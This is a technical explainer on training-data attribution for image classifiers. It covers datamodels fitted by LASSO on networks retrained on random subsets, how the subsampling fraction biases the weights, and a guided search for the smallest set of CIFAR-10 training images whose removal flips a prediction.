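# Using training-data attribution to find brittle predictions and similar training examples in deep networks

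## What training-data attribution measures

Training-data attribution methods trace a machine-learning model's output on a given input back to its training examples. They give each training example a score for how much its presence in the training set changes that output. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) lists model debugging, data curation and finding mislabelled examples among the uses of these scores.

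An image classifier is the simplest setting for showing what the scores mean. CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, sorted into ten classes such as dog, ship and aeroplane. A neural network learns from the 50,000 labelled photographs in the training set. Researchers hold back the other 10,000, the test set, to check the result. Suppose a trained network correctly labels one test photograph as a dog. That photograph is the target example, the input whose prediction someone wants to explain.

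We can ask which training photographs the network's answer depends on, meaning that it would have answered differently without them, and which ones resemble the target. The two lists can differ. A training picture of a nearly identical dog may have made no difference to the answer, because the network could have learned the same thing from forty others, while a picture of a cat in the same pose may have made a wrong answer much more likely.

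### The margin, averaged over training runs

To find what an answer depends on, we need a way to measure the answer. The network computes a score called a logit for each class and outputs the class with the highest one. The margin on the target example is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. If the correct class is dog, with a logit of 7.1, and the runner-up is cat, with 4.6, the margin is 2.5. A margin below zero means the prediction is wrong, and a margin just above zero means a small change could make it wrong.

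In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) measured the margin rather than whether the network was right or wrong, because a right-or-wrong record discards the network's confidence. On more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, such a record also had no variation to model, since either all of their networks were right or all were wrong. They also trained 200 networks on the same subset of the data and compared how each candidate measure varied across them. The margin followed a distribution close to a bell curve, which suits ordinary regression, while correctness, confidence in the correct class and the usual training loss did not.

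200 networks trained on identical data can still differ somewhat because each run starts from random parameter values and goes through the pictures in random order, often with random crops and flips. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times and changed only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, so the networks were nearly interchangeable in overall accuracy, but not in their predictions on individual images. Only 36.2% of them classified test image 776 correctly, and 60.7% classified image 796 correctly. The share that classified both correctly, 21.83%, was almost exactly what we would expect if the two outcomes were independent.

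When someone trains one network and asks which data made it fail on image 776, the answer therefore depends partly on the random seed. The usual remedy is to ask about the average over many runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) splits the output of a single run into an expected output, which depends only on the training set, and noise from the seed, which averages to zero over many runs. When researchers in this field refer to "the output" of training on some set of examples, they generally mean the expected output. They can't observe it directly, but they can estimate it. Ilyas and colleagues, for instance, trained 100 networks on the same subset and averaged their margins.

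A score based on the average prediction across training runs can miss a training point's effect on how much predictions vary between runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small regression problem. Removing one training point shifted the mean prediction more than removing any other. Removing a different point shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. An average-based score would rank that second point low despite its large effect on their spread.

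### Removing data and retraining

With the output fixed as an average margin, "depends on" gets an exact meaning. Take any set R of training examples. Its data counterfactual is the change in the output on the target example when one removes R and retrains from scratch:

effect of R = (average margin after training on everything) − (average margin after training on everything except R)

A positive value means that R was helping the correct class. When R contains a single example, the quantity is called the leave-one-out effect. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) uses a version based on correctness, which is the share of runs that classify a test image correctly with a given training example present, minus the share that do so with it absent. Both versions measure a causal effect, as in a controlled experiment, because only the presence of the chosen training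 examples changes and the rest of the procedure stays fixed.

Applying this definition directly takes a great deal of compute. Retraining once without each CIFAR-10 training image would take 50,000 runs, and that is not enough, because the difference between two runs reflects the random seed as well as the missing image. Feldman and Zhang estimate that measuring the effects takes roughly n/σ² runs, where n is the number of training examples and σ is the acceptable standard error. With n = 50,000 and σ = 0.1, that is five million runs, for a coarse estimate with a standard error of ten percentage points on the chance of a correct answer. Ilyas and colleagues, using heavily optimised code, could train about 40,000 networks a day on an eight-GPU machine, each on half of CIFAR-10. At that rate, five million runs would take four months, and training on the full dataset would take longer.

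Measuring the effects of groups of images takes even more computation. There are about 1.25 billion pairs of training images, so one run per pair would occupy the same machine for more than eighty years. The number of possible subsets has over 15,000 digits. But group effects are often the ones that matter. If the training set holds several near-copies of a picture, removing any one of them changes little because the others remain. The leave-one-out effects can therefore all be close to zero even when the prediction depends entirely on the group.

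Methods for estimating a data point's effect without refitting the model are older than deep learning. Zhu and Cangelosi trace them to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, which studies how far an estimate rests on a few observations. That work led to the influence function, which uses calculus to approximate how a fitted model would change if one data point had slightly more or less weight. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique to modern machine learning. They asked what would happen to a prediction if the model had never had a particular training point, and later work has kept that form of the question.

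Feldman and Zhang trained a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and for every training example compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. Each run contributes to the estimate for every training example, so the number of runs needed for a given precision does not grow with the size of the training set. Ilyas and colleagues kept the random subsets but replaced the comparison with a regression. When each subset is half the training set and the number of runs grows without limit, Feldman and Zhang's estimates match, up to a scaling factor, the weights of an ordinary least-squares regression that predicts whether the network is correct.

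### Scores that add up

For a given target example, an attribution method assigns a score to each training example. Most methods treat these scores as additive, so they estimate a group's effect by summing its members' scores. Under this assumption, finding the hundred training images with the largest joint effect only requires sorting the scores and taking the top hundred.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* states the price of this convenience, which is that adding scores (2026) discards interactions between training examples.

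Suppose two training pictures are near-copies, and removing either one alone has no effect on the prediction but removing both flips it. Adding one score per picture can't predict all three results, because each score must be zero to match the single removals, and their sum would then wrongly predict that removing both has no effect.

A datamodel is an additive set of scores that also makes explicit predictions. In its linear form, for a fixed target example x and any subset S′ of the training set, it says:

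average margin on x after training on S′ ≈ θ₀ + (sum of the weights θᵢ of the training examples i that are in S′)

Here θ₀ is the intercept, and each θᵢ is the datamodel weight of one training example. A positive weight means the example's presence helps the correct class, and a negative weight means it hurts. Ilyas and colleagues train many networks on random subsets of the training data, then fit the weights by regression. Each target example has its own datamodel, so every CIFAR-10 test image has 50,000 weights.

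The formula reduces the data counterfactual to a short sum. The predictions with and without R share every weight except those of the examples in R, so they differ by the sum of those weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the datamodel for the dog photograph predicts a margin of 2.0 on the full training set, and that five training dogs have weights of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. These add up to 2.2, so the predicted margin without the five is −0.2, and the datamodel predicts that networks trained without them will, on average, get the photograph wrong. This prediction can be tested by retraining networks without the five dogs.

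Ilyas and colleagues ran such checks on a large scale. For many target images, they removed between 10 and 1,280 training images, chosen in five ways, then retrained and compared the true change in margin with the summed weights of the removed images. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on Functional Map of the World, a collection of satellite images labelled by land use. These correlations are high for a method that replaces training a deep network with addition, and Ilyas and colleagues concede that they have very little justification for why a linear formula should work so well. Because each correlation pools many images and set sizes, the predictions could still be far off for particular sets.

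Ilyas and colleagues found that the training images with the largest weights looked like the target, even though the regression uses no pixels. Its input for each trained network is a row of 50,000 ones and zeros that record which training images were present. The most positive weights tended to fall on similar images of the same class, and the most negative on similar images of other classes. This makes sense if a network's answer on a picture responds most to training pictures that share its features. For a picture of a dog, a similar dog labelled "dog" would raise the margin, and a cat in the same pose would lower it. In ImageNet, a far larger photo collection, Feldman and Zhang had already found that most of the 1,641 same-class pairs they singled out for high influence were visibly alike.

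Still, this is only a tendency, and the definition of a weight does not guarantee it. Koh and Liang found that influence differed from plain pixel similarity on a simple classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. Some training 7s made the model less likely to recognise a test 7. Unlike pixel similarity, influence depended on how badly the model fitted a training point and on how much the rest of the data limited the change in the model when that point was removed.

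### One network or the learning algorithm

Because datamodels predict an average over runs, they describe a learning algorithm and its data rather than any one trained network. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make this distinction precise by splitting the expected squared error of an attribution method's prediction into two parts. The reducible part is the squared gap between the prediction and the average output, which a better method can shrink. The irreducible part is the variance between runs, which comes from the seed and can't be explained by the training data. They argue that most attribution methods can therefore predict what would happen if someone trained a new network without a given example, but not how an existing network would have turned out without it.

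Ilyas and Engstrom propose a way to study the existing network as well. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, which makes training deterministic, so any change in the output must come from the change in the data. Averaging these output changes over many seeds shows how the training algorithm behaves.

Someone auditing a dataset, or asking whether a prediction would survive the loss of some data, has good reason to want the average, but someone investigating an error by one deployed network may not. For Jordan's image 776, a datamodel could show which training pictures raise or lower the average margin, but not why a particular network was among the 36.2% that got the image right. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports that even the true effect of removing an example varies with the random start and the composition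 of the training batches, and recommends checking a score's variance before trusting it.

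## Estimating a datamodel by retraining on random subsets

Each training run supplies one data point for the regression behind a datamodel. Ilyas and colleagues collect these data points and fit the weights in five steps:

1. Choose the subsampling fraction α, the share of the training set that each run uses. On CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 means 25,000 of the 50,000 images.
2. Draw m random subsets of exactly that size.
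3. Train a new network from scratch on each subset, with the same architecture and settings every time.
4. Record each network's margin on every target example, together with a row of 50,000 ones and zeros that marks which training images it had. The network itself has no further use.
5. For each target example, fit a linear regression that predicts the margins from the rows.

The regression is a LASSO, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. For a target example x, it finds the weights that minimise

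(1/m) × Σᵢ (predicted margin on x for Sᵢ − observed margin on x for Sᵢ)² + λ × Σⱼ |θⱼ|

Here Sᵢ is the i-th subset, and the predicted margin is the intercept plus the weights of the images in Sᵢ. The first term is the average squared error over the m runs. The second term is the sum of the absolute values of all 50,000 weights, multiplied by λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. An image's weight stays at exactly zero if making it non-zero would reduce the error by less than it would increase the penalty.

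Ilyas and colleagues chose this penalty because they did not expect a prediction to depend on every training image. The penalty also reduces overfitting, since plain least squares with 50,000 weights to estimate can fit the random variation in its runs and then predict new ones badly. On CIFAR-10, a regression without the penalty on 300,000 runs had a larger error on new subsets than a regression with a well-chosen penalty on 10,000. To choose λ for each target example, they set aside 50,000 runs, fitted the regression to the rest at 100 values of λ, and kept the value that best predicted the held-out runs. They then refitted with all the runs.

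### What to record, and for which targets

Ilyas and colleagues record the margin because, unlike correctness, it varies across retrained models for every image and roughly follows a normal distribution, which suits least squares. They treat their normality test as a rule of thumb, since a regression can succeed on outputs that fail it.

The same pool of networks can be used to estimate a datamodel for every target example, because training on a subset does not depend on the target and running a trained network on one more image takes very little compute. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used the same runs to estimate datamodels for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, training and test. The drawback is that errors in different datamodels are correlated. A network with unusually high confidence on one dog picture tends to have high confidence on other dogs too, so if the datamodels of several similar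 dogs all give a large positive weight to the same training picture, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

When the target is itself a training image, the regression uses only the runs whose subset excluded it. The margin of a network trained on the image would mostly reflect that the network had learned its label. Excluding such networks means that the regression estimates the same thing as it does for a test image, which is how other images in the training set affect the prediction on an image the network has not seen. At α = 0.75, this leaves only a quarter of the runs for each training image.

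### Cost and accuracy in 2022

On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues used ResNet-9, a small image network that took 17 seconds to train on half the data with one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. At that speed, 300,000 runs take about 59 days on one processor, or a little over a week on eight. Their second dataset, Functional Map of the World (FMoW), had 21,404 training images in 62 land-use categories, and for it they used the larger ResNet-18. In total they trained about four million networks:

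| α | CIFAR-10 networks | Their accuracy | FMoW networks | Their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,500,000 | 71.6% | none | – |
| 0.2 | 750,000 | 81.6% | 375,000 | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 300,000 | 89.6% | 150,000 | 26.0% |
| 0.75 | 600,000 | 91.8% | 300,000 | 31.2% |

The same architectures reached 93.0% and 33.8% when trained on all the data. So a datamodel fitted at α = 0.1 describes networks that make about four times as many errors as the networks people would use.

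The regressions also required a lot of computation. The table of ones and zeros for 300,000 runs took up about 60 gigabytes, and standard LASSO packages either ran out of memory or did not finish in a reasonable time. A version that ran on graphics processors took several hours per datamodel. Even at two hours each, 60,000 datamodels would have taken about 85 times as long as training the networks. Ilyas and colleagues instead solved the regressions for many target examples at once, since they all use the same table.

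Estimates of how many training runs the method needs depend on the desired accuracy. *DsDm* (2024), which uses datamodels to select training data, puts the minimum at thousands of models. *TRAK* (2023), which proposes a way to calculate scores with less compute, puts the number for accurate predictions at tens or even hundreds of thousands. The procedure can also be used for other kinds of model. *DataMIL* (2025) applies the same regression to robot control, training each policy on a random part of the demonstration data, and notes that the method takes a lot of compute.

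To check the fit, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random subsets of the same size, trained 100 networks on each, and compared the average margins with the datamodels' predictions. The correlation was above 0.99 across all test images pooled together. Some images have higher margins than others whatever the subset, so part of this correlation reflects differences between images that a datamodel could capture with its intercept alone. They also show that the relationship holds within single images, but illustrate it with only three.

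### A weight as a difference between two averages

With enough runs, the regression gives the same values as Feldman and Zhang's comparison of networks trained with and without each image. This is easiest to derive when each subset includes each training image independently with probability p.

Let zᵢ be 1 if image i is in the subset and 0 if not, and let y be the margin on the target. Because the zᵢ are independent, least squares with unlimited runs gives each image the weight it would have if it were the only one in the regression:

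θᵢ = Cov(zᵢ, y) / Var(zᵢ)

The variance of zᵢ is p(1 − p). The covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap between the average margin with image i and the average margin without it. The common factor cancels, which leaves

θᵢ = (average margin with image i) − (average margin without image i)

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, prove this equality for every p. They also show that, with unlimited runs, the LASSO penalty moves each weight towards zero by λ/(2p(1 − p)) and sets to zero any weight smaller than that in magnitude. Summing the weights therefore tends to understate the effect of a group of examples that all shift the model's output in the same direction.

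Ilyas and colleagues draw subsets of a fixed size, which makes the zᵢ slightly dependent, since including one image leaves fewer places for the others. Among n training images, the correlation between any two is −1/(n − 1). If Dᵢ is the difference of averages for image i, the least-squares equations become

(n/(n − 1)) × θᵢ − (1/(n − 1)) × (sum of all weights) = Dᵢ

The solution whose weights sum to zero is θᵢ = (1 − 1/n) × Dᵢ. With 50,000 images the factor is 0.99998, so the regression weight and the difference of averages are practically identical. Ilyas and colleagues state the result for α = 0.5 with a slightly different factor. The constants in their appendix proof are inconsistent, because one line implies a correlation of −2/n and the next uses −1/(2n), but the two methods still agree up to scale.

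Training on subsets of a single size, set by α, doesn't show how the margin changes with the amount of training data. Adding the same constant to every weight and lowering the intercept to match leaves all predictions for subsets of that size unchanged. The LASSO penalty resolves this ambiguity by keeping the typical weight at zero. This is harmless when someone removes ten images, but when they remove a thousand, the datamodel leaves out whatever harm comes simply from having less data.

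The two methods agree in the limit, but with a realistic number of runs, the choice between them matters a good deal. Ilyas and colleagues started from Feldman and Zhang's estimator, changed one component at a time, and tested each version on new subsets. Rank correlation measures how well the predictions order the true outputs. The last column is the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen correct run above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

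| Method | Runs | Output | Rank correlation | Correct run ranked above wrong run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 25,000 | Correctness | 0.028 | 0.529 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | Correctness | 0.053 | 0.555 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | Margin | 0.213 | 0.653 |
| LASSO | 100,000 | Margin | 0.320 | 0.724 |

Replacing correctness with the margin gave the largest gain. It even gave better predictions of correctness, the output that Feldman and Zhang had used. Switching to the LASSO improved the results again with no extra runs.

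A rough calculation shows why the plain difference of averages does so poorly. Each estimated weight is noisy, and a prediction at α = 0.5 sums 25,000 of them, so the noise in the prediction has about n/m times the variance of the output itself. With 50,000 images and 25,000 runs, that is twice the output's variance, and with 100,000 runs it is still half. The LASSO reduces this noise by setting most of the small, noisy weights to zero. Feldman and Zhang could use a few thousand runs because they wanted only the pairs with the largest influence, which are each large enough to distinguish from the noise.

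The 0.320 in the table and the 0.99 above measure different things. The table averages results from separate datamodels, so differences between easy and hard images do not inflate its values. It also appears to use outputs from single runs, where the random seed accounts for much of the variation, whereas the 0.99 uses averages over 100 networks.

### How the subsampling fraction changes the weights

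A difference of averages depends on what else is in the subsets, and α controls that. Suppose the training set contains two copies, A and B, of the same picture, and either one is enough for the network to get the target right. The average margin is +1 if at least one copy is present and −1 if both are missing, regardless of the other images. Each subset includes each copy independently with probability p, which plays the role of α.

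The margin is always +1 when A is present. When A is missing, the margin is +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, so it averages 2p − 1. The weight of A is the difference between the two averages, 1 − (2p − 1) = 2(1 − p), and B has the same weight.

| | Drop in margin from removing one copy | Drop from removing both | Margin with neither copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 2 | −1 |
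| Datamodel, p = 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.62 |
| Datamodel, p = 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.50 |
| Datamodel, p = 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | −0.98 |

At p = 0.9 the datamodel is nearly right about the effect of removing one copy, but it wrongly predicts that the network will still get the target right when both are removed. Only one subset in a hundred lacks both copies, so the runs contain little evidence that the pair matters. At p = 0.5 the predicted drop for removing both is exactly right, but the datamodel also predicts a drop of 1 for removing a single copy, which actually has no effect. At p = 0.1 a subset that contains one copy usually lacks the other, so the datamodel assigns each copy almost the full effect of removing both. Adding the two weights then counts most of that effect twice.

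With k copies instead of two, each copy's weight is 2(1 − p)^(k − 1). For ten copies at p = 0.5, each weight is 0.004 and their sum is 0.04, although removing all ten copies would lower the margin by 2. A penalty of λ = 0.002 is enough to set all ten weights to zero. At p = 0.1, each copy gets 0.77 and the group is easy to find, but the sum of 7.7 is nearly four times too large. The sum equals 2 at about p = 0.23. A large α therefore reveals the effects of small groups, but revealing those of large groups requires a small α.

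Using a small α and correcting the scale afterwards would hide the effect of images that work only together. If the target needs both A and B, each gets a weight of 2p, which is 0.2 at p = 0.1, even though removing either one would lower the margin by 2. Ilyas and colleagues also argue against a small α because an unusual target may depend on just a few training images. When 90% of the data is missing from every run, the margin also varies because of all the other missing images, so the regression spreads weight over many of them and may fail to single out the few that matter.

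Ilyas and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation with 125 data points, each having some of 150 features. Some features occurred in a tenth of the points and others in up to half. For each feature, they compared the true effect of removing every point that had it with the effect their datamodels predicted. The predictions were most accurate at high α for rare features, which define small groups, and at low α for common features. The simulation used linear regression rather than a deep network, and they say they lack a precise theory of α. On real photographs, datamodels fitted at different α can give their largest weights to different training images for the same target.

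One way to avoid choosing α is to average the weights over every α between 0 and 1. Ilyas and colleagues point out that this gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In the example with k copies, each copy receives 2/k, so the total is always 2. But the average requires training runs at many fractions, and it still mispredicts the effect of removing part of a group. Removing five of ten copies changes nothing, while their Shapley values predict a drop of 1. Ilyas and colleagues instead fitted separate datamodels at several fractions. For removing chosen images from the full training set, they mainly report results with α = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 on the satellite images.

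### Why a linear formula might work

Ilyas and colleagues left open why linear datamodels work. To explain it, Saunshi and colleagues began by splitting the average margin into parts. Any function of which training images are present can be written as a constant, plus a term for each image, plus a term for each pair, each triple and so on. The best linear datamodel captures the constant and the single-image terms. Its average squared error is the sum of the squared sizes of all the other terms, so explaining why linear datamodels work means explaining why the interactions between images are small.

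Saunshi and colleagues start with two random training sets that partly overlap. We would expect networks trained on them to give similar outputs for a test image. An interaction term for a large group of images would reduce this agreement, because swapping any one image in the group changes the term. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the stronger the agreement is, the smaller the interaction terms must be. The proof uses nothing specific to neural networks, but the expectation that the outputs will agree is an intuition about how networks learn. The argument therefore explains one regularity by assuming another, which is also unexplained but is easier to believe and takes less computation to measure.

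Researchers estimated the interaction terms for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images without fitting any datamodels, using 10,000 training images and subsets of about 5,000. For almost half of the test images, the interactions made up less than 10% of the total. The linear fit looked best where networks were confidently right or wrong and worst where the average margin was near zero.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the total includes the square of the average margin. If an image has an average margin of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 across subsets, the total is 25 + 1 = 26. Interactions can then make up at most 1/26 of the total (about 4%), even if a linear datamodel explains none of the variation between subsets. A confident prediction will therefore score well on this measure however poorly the weights predict that variation. The poor scores for images with margins near zero may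 partly have the same cause, and removing a little data is most likely to change the prediction for those images.

Saunshi and colleagues' account of the margin itself is more convincing. Suppose a network recognises a picture once it has trained on enough closely related ones. The probability of a correct answer then stays near 1 until many of the related pictures are gone, and falls quickly after that. Removing any one of them hardly changes the probability, so adding up the individual effects greatly underestimates the effect of removing many. The margin, unlike the probability, has no upper limit. In their example, the probability follows an S-shaped curve in the number of related pictures. The logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which is closely related to the margin, falls by the same amount with each picture removed, so the effects add up exactly. This fits the large gain that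 Ilyas and colleagues got from replacing correctness with the margin.

Real margins can't be exactly additive, though. If they were, a training image would have the same weight at every α. The differences between datamodels fitted at different fractions point to real interactions, even if estimation noise accounts for some of them. A datamodel can miss such interactions and still predict margins accurately on random subsets. For the pair of duplicates at p = 0.9, the best linear fit misses 82% of the variance in the margin, yet its average squared error is only 0.03, because subsets with neither copy are so rare.

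Saunshi and colleagues also bound the error in predicting the effect of removing a group of images by summing their weights. At p = 0.5, the bound doubles with every two images in the group, so it is useless for a group of forty. They note that the effects Ilyas and colleagues measured grew no faster than linearly with the number of images removed, far below this worst case. Theory therefore gives little support for trusting the sums for large groups, and that trust depends on retraining tests.

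### Reducing the runs, or dropping linearity

If only a few training images affect a prediction, it should be possible to find them with far fewer training runs than there are images. *STRIDE* (2026) applies results from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few sums of those numbers. When k of n weights are non-zero, the number of measurements needed grows as k × log(n/k). For 100 influential images out of 50,000, that is about 620, multiplied by a constant that the formula omits. The paper reproduces a standard proof that small subsets are enough, provided that the images in any small group appear in mostly different subsets. The k × log(n/k) estimate is optimistic for deep networks, whose margins vary with the random seed and may depend slightly on thousands of images. It also assumes that the images' effects are additive.

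Ilyas and colleagues had suggested using the weights estimated so far to choose each new subset, instead of drawing all the subsets at random in advance. In the duplicate example, such a procedure could leave out A and B together as soon as either received some weight, whereas only one random subset in a hundred lacks both.

Other work drops the linear form. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) divides the training data into groups and fits a compact model of their joint effects to the results of retraining. The model can represent redundant groups, any one of which is enough, as well as groups that help only in combination. *ProxySPEX* (2025) offers related evidence from explaining predictions by hiding parts of the input rather than parts of the training set. There the LASSO stopped improving as the number of trials grew, while a method that also fitted interactions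 continued to improve. The number of possible interactions between individual images is a serious obstacle. Grouping the images makes the problem manageable, but someone has to define the groups first.

Checking a set of scores also takes retraining, but it is better established that this can be done with fewer runs. The usual check is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the outputs predicted by summing scores and the outputs of networks retrained on random subsets. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* corrects for the bias from using few subsets and few seeds. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction gave an LDS as accurate as 96 subsets without it. Estimating the seed noise separately reduced the number of retrainings by a factor of two to five on image and language tasks. These corrections reduce the number of runs needed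 to test a datamodel, but not the number needed to fit one.

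## Finding a small set of training points whose removal flips a prediction

The datamodel for one CIFAR-10 picture has 50,000 weights, too many to read. A more useful summary is the smallest number of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify the picture. If that number is fifteen, someone can look at each image, but if it is several thousand, no small group of images explains the correct answer.

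Ilyas and colleagues define the data support of a target example x as the smallest set R of training images that satisfies

average margin on x after training on everything except R < 0

A target's data support is the smallest set of training points whose removal makes trained networks misclassify the target on average. Several sets may tie for smallest. The prediction is brittle if its data support is small relative to the training set. If networks trained on all the data already misclassify the target on average, the data support is empty.

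An average margin below zero does not guarantee that most networks get the target wrong. If 60% of networks are right with a margin of 0.5 after a removal and 40% are wrong with a margin of −1.0, the average is −0.1, so the removal counts as a flip even though most networks still answer correctly. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and keep zero as a natural threshold. Such cases are probably uncommon, because margins on a single image roughly follow a bell curve, so an average below zero usually means that more than half of the networks are wrong. But that majority can be small. If margins vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1, an average of −0.1 means that only about 54% of networks are wrong.

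### From every possible set to a sorted list

To find the data support exactly, we would have to remove every image in turn, then every pair, then every triple, retraining after each removal, until one pushed the average margin below zero. The pairs alone would take decades of computing, and CIFAR-10 has about 21 trillion triples of training images.

Statisticians study a closely related problem called most influential subset selection, which is to find the k training samples whose removal changes a model most, for a fixed k. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) examines this problem for ordinary linear regression and contrasts robustness to such removals with what the bootstrap measures, stability when randomly chosen samples are missing. A model can be very stable under random removals and still change a great deal when the worst k samples are removed.

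A linear datamodel predicts that removing a set of training images lowers the margin by the sum of their weights. The best set of size k is therefore the k images with the largest weights, so finding it only requires sorting, and the only thing left to search for is k. This set is the best choice only according to the datamodel. If the images' real effects are not additive, a smaller set may also flip the prediction.

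### The guided search

Ilyas and colleagues use the datamodel to decide which images to remove and retraining to decide how many. For each target example, they:

1. Sort the training images by datamodel weight, largest first.
2. Remove the top k images for k = 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 and 1,280. For each k, train 20 new networks on the remaining data and average their margins on the target.
3. Fit a curve to the eight averages that never rises as k grows.
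4. Find the k at which the curve reaches zero, and round up.
5. Add 20% to that number, and take that many images from the top of the list.
6. Retrain without those images and check that the average margin is below zero.

The support estimate is the size of the set from step 5. If step 6 confirms that removing this set flips the prediction, the estimate is an upper bound on the size of the data support, because the data support is the smallest set whose removal flips the prediction.

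Step 3 fits the curve by isotonic regression, which finds the non-increasing sequence closest to the measured averages, and then joins the points with straight lines. If the measured margin were 0.9 at k = 20 and 1.1 at k = 40, the rise would probably be noise, and the regression would replace both values with 1.0. A linear datamodel predicts that the margin will fall steadily as long as the removed images have positive weights, and Ilyas and colleagues plot five images whose margins do fall this way. If the margin is still positive after 1,280 removals, we learn only that this ordering did not produce a flip within that range.

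The extra 20% is needed because the average margin at the crossing point should be close to zero, so newly trained networks could classify the target correctly or incorrectly. When Ilyas and colleagues removed only the number of images at the crossing point, the retrained networks misclassified 67% of the targets on average. Removing 20% more images raised the figure to 92%. For the other 8% of targets, the search gives an estimate of the support but no confirmed upper bound.

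Testing eight sizes with 20 networks each takes 160 networks per target, or 180 if the final check also uses 20. ResNet-9 should take about 34 seconds to train on nearly all of CIFAR-10, twice its time on half, so a search with 180 networks would take about 1.7 hours on one GPU. Searching for all 10,000 test images would take 1.8 million networks, six times as many as the datamodels at α = 0.5 required. A binary search over k would need to test only three or four of the eight sizes. Ilyas and colleagues mention this option but measured every size for simplicity.

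### A worked example, with and without retraining

Suppose, with invented numbers, that networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 have an average margin of 3.0 on a picture of a dog. The ten largest datamodel weights sum to 1.2, the top 20 to 2.1 and the top 40 to 3.3. Someone then removes the top images and retrains:

| Images removed | Sum of their weights | Predicted margin | Average margin after retraining |
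|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 3.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 80 | – | – | −1.4 |

The last column already falls at every step, so isotonic regression leaves it unchanged. Between 40 and 80 removals, the margin falls by 1.6, or 0.04 per image. At that rate, it reaches zero five removals after the 40th, at k = 45. Adding 20% gives a final estimate of 54 images.

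Linear interpolation between the last two measurements gives a margin of −0.36 at 54 removals. If individual margins have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 20 networks has a standard error of about 0.22. An error of that size in the measurements near zero would move the crossing by five or six images, so removing nine extra images is more than enough to allow for it.

Ilyas and colleagues also describe a shortcut that needs no retraining once the datamodel exists. It adds up the weights from the top of the list and stops at the first k whose sum exceeds the average margin. If images 21 to 40 in the example have equal weights, each weight is (3.3 − 2.1) / 20 = 0.06. Fifteen of these images bring the sum to 3.0, exactly the average margin, and the sixteenth brings it above the margin, so the shortcut gives k = 36. Judging by the retrained networks, removing 36 images would leave the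 margin at about 0.4, and the networks would still classify the dog correctly on average. The shortcut stops too early here because the datamodel slightly overstates the effect of each group.

Across their 300 test images, Ilyas and colleagues found that the shortcut's estimates were highly correlated with those from the guided search, so the shortcut is useful for ranking test images from most to least brittle. The correlation is weaker evidence that removing a particular 36 training images would flip a particular prediction, since the estimates could rank the test images correctly and still all be too low.

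In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) studied text classifiers. They used influence functions to estimate how much removing each training text would change a predicted probability, then sorted the estimates and added them up until the total was enough to move the prediction across the decision threshold. A stronger version of the method then updates the model as if that set had been removed and looks for a smaller set within it. They tested it on five tasks with logistic regression, a simple model that weighs a text's features and turns the total into a probability.

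On movie reviews with word-based features, the method found a set for 78% of test texts, and retraining without the set flipped the prediction in essentially every case. On tweets with features from the language model BERT, it found a set for 90% of test texts, but retraining flipped the prediction for only 68% of all test texts, so about a quarter of the sets failed. On graded essays, it found a set for at most 12%. Regularised logistic regression has a single best solution for any training set, so the failures must come from errors in the summed estimates rather than from the random seed. Deep networks add seed noise to those errors, which is a good reason to treat any support estimate as provisional until someone has retrained without the set.

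### How brittle CIFAR-10 predictions are

Ilyas and colleagues ran the guided search on 300 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images, 30 from each class. For 20% of the images, the support estimate was below 40 training images, or 0.08% of the training set. For more than a quarter it was below 100, and for about half it was 250 or less.

The paper is inconsistent about the last figure. Its results section gives 250 images and calls them 0.4% of the training set, while its introduction says fewer than 200 images are enough for half the test set and also calls them 0.4%. Out of 50,000 images, 200 is 0.4% and 250 is 0.5%. The conference version of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues also gives 200 but prints the percentage as 4%, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. The more cautious figure to use is 250.

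Either count is small compared with the 25,000 random images whose removal lowers the same networks' accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. A few hundred images can flip a prediction because they are chosen for that one target. Each of the 300 test images has its own set, so the result does not mean that deleting any one set of 250 images would make networks fail on half the test set. Measuring the sets as a share of the whole training set also understates their size, because the largest weights tend to fall on images of the target's own class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so if all 250 came from that class, they would be 5% of it.

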